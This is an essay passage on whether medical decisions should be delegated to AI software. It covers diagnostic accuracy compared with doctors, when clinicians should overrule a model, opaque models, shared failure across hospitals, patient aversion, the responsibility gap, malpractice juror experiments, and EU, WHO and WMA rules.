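Eye screening shows how much reaching more patients can matter. If 190 of 1,000 people with diabetes had eye disease that needed specialist care, a specialist who made no mistakes but saw only half of the 1,000 would find 95 cases. Software that examined everyone and detected 87% of cases, the rate IDx-DR achieved in its American trial, would find 165. It would still find more than the specialist if it examined only 58% of the patients.

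This is a good argument for delegation in such places, but it differs from Meehl's. It would support even a mediocre program, since finding 60% of cases is better than finding none. It therefore justifies using the software only while no doctor is available, and a government could misuse it as a reason not to train doctors. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, expect hospitals to use time saved by AI to treat more patients rather than give each one more time with a doctor. That may be an improvement for people who now get no care.

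A diagnosis also helps only if treatment follows. At the accuracy found in the trial, the software would refer about 75 healthy people along with the 165 ill ones. A region that lacks eye specialists would then need 240 specialist appointments.

### The man with the broken leg

Doctors often object that a formula can't allow for unusual facts about a patient. Meehl gave the best-known example himself. A formula predicts with 84% probability that a professor will go to the movies on Friday night. If the researcher then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast, the researcher should obviously ignore the formula.

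Grove and Meehl dispute the view that a doctor should always be free to overrule a machine. When a doctor and a formula agree, they are right equally often, so a doctor who was usually right when they disagreed would do better than the formula overall. The studies show that clinicians seldom do better, so their departures from the formula must be wrong at least as often as they are right.

Suppose a formula gives the correct answer for 80 of 100 patients, and a doctor disagrees with it on 20 of the 100. If she is right in 8 of those cases and wrong in 12, she ends up with 76 correct answers. She will probably remember the 8 patients for whom she corrected the formula, and may never find out about the 12 she got wrong.

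But a clinician can disagree with a formula without overruling it. Many clinicians in these studies had weighed the same facts differently, or inconsistently. Grove and Meehl acknowledge that doctors might usually be right when they act on a real broken leg, and that a larger number of ordinary misjudgements could hide this. They knew of no study that had separated the two. The trials in which doctors with a language model scored below the model alone don't separate them either, because an average score doesn't show why a doctor rejected a particular answer.

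The broken leg is convincing because anyone can verify the cast and everyone knows what it prevents. Grove and Meehl think such facts are rare in predictions of human behavior, but they are probably more common in medicine. Examples include the Chinese lung-cancer patient's active tuberculosis and a pregnancy that began after a woman's last prescription. A sensible rule for many systems would let doctors overrule the software when they can name a well-established fact it did not have, but discourage them from overruling it merely because a patient seems different.

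That rule would have been a mistake in the Swedish mammography trial, where radiologists looking at the same images as the software kept false alarms down by overruling it. How freely doctors should overrule a system depends on how often it is wrong when they disagree with it, and a hospital has to measure that for each kind of output.

The example also gives a reason for someone to check the decision before it takes effect, because the machine may lack a fact that a person could find out. The person checking doesn't have to be the one who decides. A nurse with a short list of questions could find out that a patient is pregnant and send the case to a doctor.

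### Decisions nobody can explain

A neural network can contain millions of weights, and even its developers often can't say why it flagged one patient and cleared another. Critics argue that doctors should not act on advice that nobody can explain. London replied in 2019 that doctors do this constantly. Sparrow and Hatherley quote his examples: doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and still aren't sure why lithium stabilizes mood.

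London also gave examples of convincing explanations that led to harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because theory predicted that this would make the cancer less likely to return, but trials eventually showed the theory was false. He argued that if tests matter more than explanations, then preferring a simple model to a more accurate opaque one exposes patients to avoidable harm, and he called a blanket preference for simple models a "lethal prejudice".

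His argument refutes the claim that nobody may ever use an unexplained system, but it also sets a standard that little medical software has met. Doctors can rely on a drug they don't understand because trials have measured what it does to patients. There is evidence of that kind for the Saudi sepsis alert, but not for MAI-DxO, Microsoft's simulated panel of doctors. Unlike a tablet, which has the same ingredients in every hospital, software also depends on how local staff record patient information.

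Looking inside a model can reveal errors that an accuracy test misses. Testing the pneumonia model on more records from the same hospitals would have supported its prediction that patients with asthma were low-risk, because those records reflected the intensive care these patients had received. Researchers recognized the danger because they could see what the model had learned about asthma. A trial that used the model's advice to send patients home might also have revealed the danger, but patients could have died in the process.

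Sparrow and Hatherley accept London's comparison as far as medical outcomes go. They object that patients also want to make their own choices, and that an opaque recommendation can hide value judgements a patient would reject. They add that a patient who gets less than another is owed a reason she could at least recognize as relevant. This matters more when a patient is refused a transplant than when software reads a photograph of her eye. A woman who learns that the software found bleeding in her retina doesn't need to know how each weight contributed, because a specialist can look for the bleeding.

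Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, give a more practical answer. Clinicians may prefer a system they can understand to a more accurate one they can't, and designers have reason to respect that preference because the extra accuracy would be wasted if doctors ignored the system. This is a good reason to build understandable decision support, but it loses its force when the system doesn't need a clinician to accept its advice. Other considerations still support making autonomous systems understandable. Blackman, who reviewed the debate in 2025, finds the case against black boxes compelling for autonomous systems but not for medical AI in general.

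Adding an explanation to an opaque system may not solve the problem. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, citing a paper by Boris Babic and colleagues, describes the usual method. A second, simpler model supplies the reasons by imitating the outputs of the opaque model, which still makes the decisions. The stated reason can therefore differ from the real one. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians understand a system, work more accurately with it and justify their decisions. A trial could test whether it does so for a particular system by giving some doctors the explanation and others only the output.

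Outsiders can also find faults in a system without understanding how it works. Critics exposed the British liver score's mistake about cancer by comparing its predictions for otherwise identical patients with and without the disease. The same test works on a black box if its owner lets outsiders run the system.

### Relying on a machine without trusting it

A patient who trusts her doctor expects correct answers and also expects the doctor to care what happens to her. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that AI can be reliable but can't be trustworthy in this sense. Software can't take on an obligation, which matters because of a part of the reasoning that Mainz (2023) summarizes in *Medical AI*: when a patient trusts a clinician, the clinician acquires a moral obligation to do what the patient has entrusted to her.

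Mainz objects that at least one philosophical account of trust allows AI to be trustworthy. Some philosophers, for example, define trusting a system as relying on it with little monitoring or control. People can trust a machine under that definition, but trust becomes less attractive, because a doctor who stopped checking the software would trust it more and be more likely to pass on its mistakes.

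Trust could still affect patients' health. Sparrow and Hatherley point out that people who trust their clinicians find it easier to reveal sensitive information, and they cite evidence that such people also report better health. The link with better health is only a correlation, and people whose treatment went well have more reason to trust their doctors. But distrust could plausibly do harm by leading patients to hide symptoms, which neither a doctor nor a chatbot could then take into account. Some people, however, may tell a program things they would be ashamed to tell a person.

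*Before and beyond trust* (Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues, 2022) recommends putting less effort into winning people's trust, which can leave them exposed, and more into making reliance safe through law and regulation. Patients already rely on infusion pumps and laboratory machines in this way. They expect the hospital to have chosen a good pump and to maintain it, without expecting the pump to care about them.

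Hatherley is probably right about the difference between trust and reliance. That difference is a reason to keep people involved in care, but not a reason to stop software from making one decision within it. Grove and Meehl illustrate this with a doctor who chooses penicillin for a sore throat because studies show that it works best. She can still listen to the patient and explain the choice kindly. They add that a doctor who uses a less accurate method because it feels warmer is putting her own feelings before the patient's good.

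### One mistake in every hospital

Sparrow and Hatherley argue that an incompetent doctor might harm dozens of patients, but a flawed program can harm hundreds of thousands, because every hospital may be using it. Comparisons of average accuracy leave out this difference in scale.

If, as the argument from accuracy implies, each hospital owes its patients the most accurate system, hospitals will all tend to buy the same one. That system will then collect the most data, which helps its maker improve it and keep its lead. Each hospital's choice is reasonable for its own patients, but together the hospitals lose the protection of having different systems.

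Suppose 10,000 people have a dangerous disease. Doctors miss it 10% of the time, independently of one another. A single model, used everywhere, normally misses 4% of cases, but it has a one in 20 chance of a hidden flaw that makes it miss 60%.

| Missed cases | Independent doctors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden flaw | about 1,000 | about 400 |
| Hidden flaw | about 1,000 | about 6,000 |
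| Average over both possibilities | 1,000 | 680 |

The model is still better on average, so shared error alone isn't enough reason to reject delegation. But the doctors would almost always miss close to 1,000 of the 10,000 cases, while the model carries a small risk of disaster. A second opinion also helps much less with the model, because a second copy would have the same flaw as the first. Two independent doctors would both miss only about 100 of the cases.

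Real doctors' mistakes are not independent, however. Doctors learn from the same textbooks and find the same cases difficult, so two of them would miss more than 100. A whole profession can also be wrong for a long time, as surgeons were about breast cancer.

A fault in software is easier to correct everywhere once somebody finds it, because its maker can change one program instead of retraining thousands of doctors. But finding it can take years. The British transplant service took more than four years to update the liver score's estimates for cancer patients. Deskilling makes this worse, because doctors who no longer do the task themselves are less likely to notice a fault.

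Following even a few patients would expose a large flaw. In the example, the normal model would miss the disease in about one of 20 people who have it, and the flawed model would miss it in about 12. A flaw that affected only a small group of patients would be much harder to detect, because the overall figures would barely change.

Sparrow and Hatherley would like hospitals to keep more than one system, as a backup, but they doubt that this will always be possible and expect it to be expensive. A second system may be worth having even if it is less accurate. One that misses 6% of cases instead of 4% is worse for the average patient, but if it doesn't share the first system's flaw, disagreements between the two would give early warning of that flaw.

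### What people dislike and what is wrong

Many people dislike the idea of a machine deciding about their health even when they know it is accurate. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered business students a free stress assessment, with the diagnosis made by either a doctor or a computer that was described as equally accurate. About 40% signed up when they expected a doctor, and about 26% when they expected a computer.

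In later experiments, the team traced much of this resistance to a belief that a machine would overlook what was unique about the patient. It disappeared when the researchers described the care as personalized, when the patient was someone other than the participant, or when the software only supported a doctor's decision.

The belief that statistics don't apply to a unique patient is partly mistaken. Grove and Meehl imagine a patient who asks how many people die during an operation and is told that the statistics don't matter because she is unique. She should not be satisfied with that answer, because those figures are the best available guide to her own risk. But the software may be missing some facts about a patient, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. A patient's worry that the software will miss something is reasonable when it concerns a particular fact, and a good system should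 let her mention it.

Nine studies in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) found that people objected to machines making such decisions in medicine, law, driving and war, even when the outcome was good. The main reason was that they saw machines as unable to think or feel fully. The studies don't show that people are right to object. If a machine's decision saves a patient's life, the machine's lack of feeling does not obviously wrong the patient.

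For *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025), Busch and colleagues surveyed more than 13,000 patients in 43 countries. Most had a favorable view of AI in health care, but about 73% wanted doctors to lead the decisions, even if the decisions were slightly less accurate as a result. In *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an American survey by Nong and Platt, about two-thirds of adults had little trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. More accurate software would not remove that doubt, because it is about the institutions using the software.

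People don't always act in line with these answers. Many already consult a chatbot before deciding whether to see a clinician, though that is a much smaller step than letting a machine decide.

Dislike affects the argument from accuracy because software can't help people who refuse to use it. If the sign-up rates in the stress experiment held for a medical test, the computer would have to do about one and a half times as much good per person as the doctor to achieve the same total. But students deciding about a stress assessment may behave very differently from people with chest pain, and the comparison doesn't apply where there is no doctor.

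The preference for a doctor also challenges the second premise. If a patient would accept a slightly higher risk of error to have a person decide, leaving the decision to a more accurate machine may not serve her interest as she sees it. She is entitled to make that trade, just as she is entitled to refuse an operation. But she needs to know how large the extra risk is, and the survey says only "slightly" higher. Her preference also doesn't entitle her to a scarce specialist whom another patient needs more.

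Most people seem happiest when the software advises a doctor, who makes the decision. In several of the trials, that arrangement lost much of the accuracy the software could have provided.

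## Who answers for a fatal error

Apart from accuracy, one reason to keep a doctor in charge is that if the patient dies, her family knows whom to ask. Even very accurate software will eventually miss a disease in someone who dies of it. The family may then want an explanation, money or somebody to blame, and these don't all have to come from the same person.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap exists when a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold anybody responsible. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines create such gaps. He assumes that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently. Ordinary machines fit this idea well because their manuals describe what they will do, so an operator who uses one accepts responsibility for the result. If the machine does something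 else, its maker is responsible.

The maker of a neural network doesn't write its rules and can't work them out from the weights, so the maker can't foresee the output in a particular case. The user can't predict or control the output either. Blaming the machine achieves nothing, because it has no intentions and punishment has no effect on it.

One of Matthias's examples is a program that detects lung-cancer cells in biopsy images. Its developers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, so it wrongly identifies some healthy people as having the disease. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible for these false alarms, since he chose the less dangerous kind of error and users knew the program's limits. Because the program is meant for places without a senior pathologist, there is none to check every result and take responsibility for it.

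Matthias worried most about machines that keep learning while people use them. That worry doesn't apply to a program that stays fixed between updates, as IDx-DR did during its eye-screening trial, but his point about unreadable weights still applies.

### Responsibility for using the software

The argument's weakest step is requiring someone to foresee the particular error. In a footnote, Matthias dismisses the reply that a maker may know how often its machine goes wrong, on the grounds that a statistic is no guarantee against errors. But a drug company can't tell which patient will have a fatal reaction either. It knows roughly how many will, and that is enough to make it responsible for testing the drug, warning doctors and deciding to sell it.

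A hospital that lets software report chest X-rays is in a similar position, because it knows the software will clear some patients who are ill. The people who chose the software can answer for whether the evidence justified using it, whether they tested it on local patients, and whether anyone checked its work afterwards. Matthias partly concedes this when he says a maker may be at fault for selling a machine without proper warnings.

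But if the hospital did all of this well and the software still missed a woman's cancer, her family may have nobody to blame. The same is true when a careful surgeon loses a patient, and Matthias himself notes that societies use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Having nobody to blame is a serious problem mainly when it also leaves the family without an explanation or compensation, or leaves the flaw uncorrected for the next patient.

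A maker or hospital can also accept responsibility in advance by promising to pay for certain errors. This settles who pays, though it doesn't make the payer guilty. Sharing responsibility among the developer, the hospital and the doctor often describes the cause of a death more accurately, but each of them can then blame the others. A workable arrangement has to name one of them for the family to claim against first.

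### Blame that falls on the nearest person

Elish (2019) has nearly the opposite worry in *Moral Crumple Zones*. She argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation, even if the operator had little control over what happened. The title refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

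Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, because they thought there was too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Managers had also put off repairs to a part that kept clogging. Newspapers nevertheless blamed the accident mainly on human error.

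In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software failed to recognize her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She may well have been looking at her phone, so she was partly to blame. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, which is to watch a machine that almost always works and take over within seconds when it doesn't.

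Elish describes a medical exception to this pattern. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technician's screen indicated that the dose had not gone through, so the technician gave it again. Investigators traced the fault to the software, and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish thinks the technicians avoided blame partly because they had no way of knowing about the malfunction, and partly because months of investigation came before the publicity.

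Doctors expect to be blamed when a machine they relied on makes a fatal error. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one doctor imagines a psychiatrist who trusts a machine's assessment of a patient who then commits suicide, and concludes: "It's still the psychiatrist's fault, you know." That is fair if the psychiatrist had time to talk to the patient and good reason to doubt the machine. It is much less fair to a doctor who has to approve a long queue of recommendations in a few seconds each. Her approval does little to protect the patient, though it gives the family someone to sue.

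### A radiologist who agreed with the software

Suppose a woman's chest X-ray shows a small tumour but is reported as normal. By the time another doctor finds the cancer, it has spread, and she dies. In the United States, her family would have to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her death. Causation can be hard to prove because she might have died even with earlier treatment.

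If the software rated the X-ray normal and a radiologist agreed, the software's mistake does not by itself excuse the radiologist. The court will ask whether a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour. If so, the radiologist is probably liable, and a hospital that employs him usually has to pay too. If most competent radiologists would have missed it, the family will probably lose the case.

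*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) considers software that recommends an unusually high dose of a chemotherapy drug for a patient with ovarian cancer. A doctor who gives that dose and harms the patient is likely to be liable, because he departed from standard care. A doctor who gives the standard dose is probably not liable, even if the software was right and the patient dies for lack of the higher dose. Doctors who want to avoid lawsuits therefore have a reason to follow the software only when it recommends standard care, which wastes any advice that is better.

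This could change once following such software becomes normal practice. American law generally protects doctors if a respectable minority of the profession accepts their treatment. The change would therefore probably protect doctors who follow the software well before it exposed those who ignore it to liability.

### A radiologist who overruled the software

If the software marked the tumour and the radiologist dismissed the mark, the legal test is the same, but jurors seem to apply it more harshly. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 adults acted as jurors in the case of a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. The table gives the results for the brain bleed. Two of its figures come from AZmed, a company that sells such software.

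| What the jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The same, with the AI's rate of wrong all-clears | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |
| The same, with the information that half its alarms are false | 48.8% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. In the chest case, which AZmed describes as a lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the abnormality and 63.5% when it had not.

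Hindsight probably explains some of this. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once jurors can see an abnormality for themselves, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. A mark the software made on the day of the scan points it out to them. Jurors also see only the one correct alarm, not the many false ones the radiologist correctly dismissed.

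Telling jurors the error rate therefore seems fair as well as effective. In screening, well over half of the alarms can be false, as they were in the Swedish mammography trial. If dismissing an alarm could later lose radiologists a lawsuit, they would have good reason to recall nearly everyone the software flagged, and many healthy women would have needless tests.

How the radiologist works also affects the verdict. A follow-up experiment with 282 participants, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, again used a case in which the radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in his duty if he looked at the scan only after seeing the AI's result. The share fell to 53% if he had looked at it both before and after. But a second reading takes time that the software could have saved.

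### Jurors on treatment advice

Experiments on treatment decisions don't support the prediction that standard care is always the legally safest choice for the doctor. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave American adults a version of the ovarian-cancer case in which the unusual dose was five times the standard one. The patient always came to harm. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment and added German adults and physicians.

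| Software's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip.)

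Under the analysis by Price and colleagues, a doctor who rejects the unusual dose and gives the standard one should be much safer from liability than a doctor who accepts the unusual dose. But no group rated him clearly more reasonable. The German physicians' ratings matter because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinion often decides the case.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. They may be right, but their participants rated a short scenario without hearing opposing experts, and most real claims settle before reaching a jury. The test that found the two responses to the unusual dose "equivalent" could rule out only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, roughly 0.8 points on this scale. The effect of following the software also seems to be shrinking. Among Americans, the gap between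 the highest and lowest ratings fell from 1.90 points to 0.71.

### An X-ray that no doctor read

If the software signed the report itself, there is no radiologist whose reading a court can judge. The woman's family could sue the hospital for choosing or monitoring the software badly. American hospitals must already check the competence of the doctors they appoint, and a court might extend this duty to software.

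The family could also sue the maker. If medical software were treated as a product, its maker would be liable for defects without proof of carelessness. American courts have mostly declined to treat it that way, reasoning that the software only advises and a doctor decides. That reasoning doesn't apply when no doctor looks at the case. Federal law gives makers some protection from such claims if their devices passed the FDA's strictest review, but most medical AI reached the market by a less strict route.

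Price and Cohen (2024), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, argue that hospitals should be broadly liable for negligent injuries within their systems, provided that makers give them the information they need. Their main reason is that the same software can perform very differently from place to place, as Epic's first sepsis model did. A hospital is better placed than a distant company to notice this. The proposal is good for software that a hospital can test and adjust, but it suits small clinics less well, since one that screens 200 eyes a year will see too few errors to learn much from them.

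### Claims and judgments so far

By 2024, no American court had squarely decided who is liable when medical AI injures a patient, and as of autumn 2026 no court appears to have published a judgment on a death caused by diagnostic AI. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the legal scholar Sara Gerke warned that unclear liability could slow safe adoption.

Two related cases have gone further in court, though neither involves a diagnosis. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product-liability claims against Character.AI, the maker of a chatbot that her 14-year-old son had used heavily before he killed himself. The ruling suggests that a court may treat an app as a product, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case. In the other case, families sued the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it relied on a faulty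 algorithm to stop paying for elderly patients' nursing care. A judge let their contract claims proceed in 2025.

The software may do harm more often than the small number of judgments suggests, because malpractice cases take years, settlements are often confidential, and a family may never learn that software was involved.

### Makers who accept liability

The case for holding the manufacturer liable is strongest for autonomous devices. The manufacturer knows most about the software's errors and can correct them for every hospital at once. It can also spread the cost of compensation across all tests. If one test in 50,000 led to a death and each death cost $1 million in compensation, the manufacturer would need to add $20 to the price of a test. Halving the deaths would save it $10 a test, which gives it a reason to improve the software. It would have less reason to do so if only doctors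 paid.

Professional bodies have taken this view too. According to Digital Diagnostics' *The AMA paves the way for AI innovation with new policy recommendations*, the American Medical Association's policy treats managing liability as a responsibility that comes with autonomous systems. The American College of Radiology's *Who Is Responsible and Liable* argues that radiologists remain responsible for now, because no radiology software in the United States is cleared to diagnose autonomously, but that makers of autonomous tools would have to carry more of the risk. This position is reasonable, though both bodies represent doctors, who benefit from it.

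Digital Diagnostics, the maker of IDx-DR, assumes liability for injuries arising from the system and has bought insurance to cover them, Imaging Technology News reports. A family doctor who offers the test therefore doesn't have to answer for a diagnosis she is not qualified to make.

However, the commitment probably couldn't cover a clinic that never passes on a referral, or a disease the software doesn't look for, such as glaucoma. It is also a fairly safe promise to make in eye screening, because a missed case usually leads to gradual loss of sight, which is hard to trace to one test, whereas a missed lung cancer can lead to a death and a large claim. The details of a contract matter too, as Doctronic's cap on claims in Utah showed.

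### European law

The European Union deals with prevention and compensation in separate laws. Its AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Hospitals must give this job to staff with the necessary training and authority. These requirements answer part of Elish's worry, since an overseer who cannot intervene would not meet them. Oversight has to suit the system's risks and autonomy, so the Act does not require a doctor to approve every output.

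None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including the triage of emergency patients, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, including medical devices.

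European data-protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. Exceptions involving health data require the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The rule may apply even if a nurse signs off on the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision when lenders relied heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a triage score that staff almost always follow could count as one. The right helps a patient who wants a doctor to review her case, but a patient who never learned that software had cleared her can't use it in time.

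The new Product Liability Directive governs compensation for products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly includes software, so the family of the woman with lung cancer could claim against the maker without proving carelessness, but they would have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused her death. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes the proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the family has shown to be likely.

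A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, so software with a disclosed 1% miss rate on abnormal X-rays may not be defective even though it missed hers. A maker can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defence. The defence is close to a legal version of Matthias's gap. A promise like the one from IDx-DR's maker could therefore protect patients better than the directive does, depending on its wording.

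In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive to make it easier to prove that carelessness with AI had caused harm. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so claims against doctors and hospitals still depend mostly on each country's law.

### The World Health Organization and the World Medical Association

In *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021), the World Health Organization says people should remain in control of medical decisions. It discusses holding everyone who developed or deployed a system jointly responsible, without having to show who was at fault, so that responsibility is not lost among many contributors. It also asks governments to consider funds that compensate patients without proof of fault.

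New Zealand already pays for many injuries from medical treatment in this way. Such a fund would pay the woman's family quickly, without requiring them to understand a neural network. But a fund paid for by taxpayers gives makers no reason to prevent the next death. Charging makers according to the number of injuries their software causes would give them some reason to prevent injuries.

The World Medical Association, which represents national medical associations, puts more weight on the individual doctor. In its statement on AI, revised in 2025, it calls for a "physician in the loop" who has the final say. Taken literally, this would rule out eye screening without a specialist and X-ray reports without a radiologist, even in places where patients would otherwise get no examination. It would also keep a doctor answerable for every output, which is fair only if hospitals give that doctor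 enough time and information to disagree.
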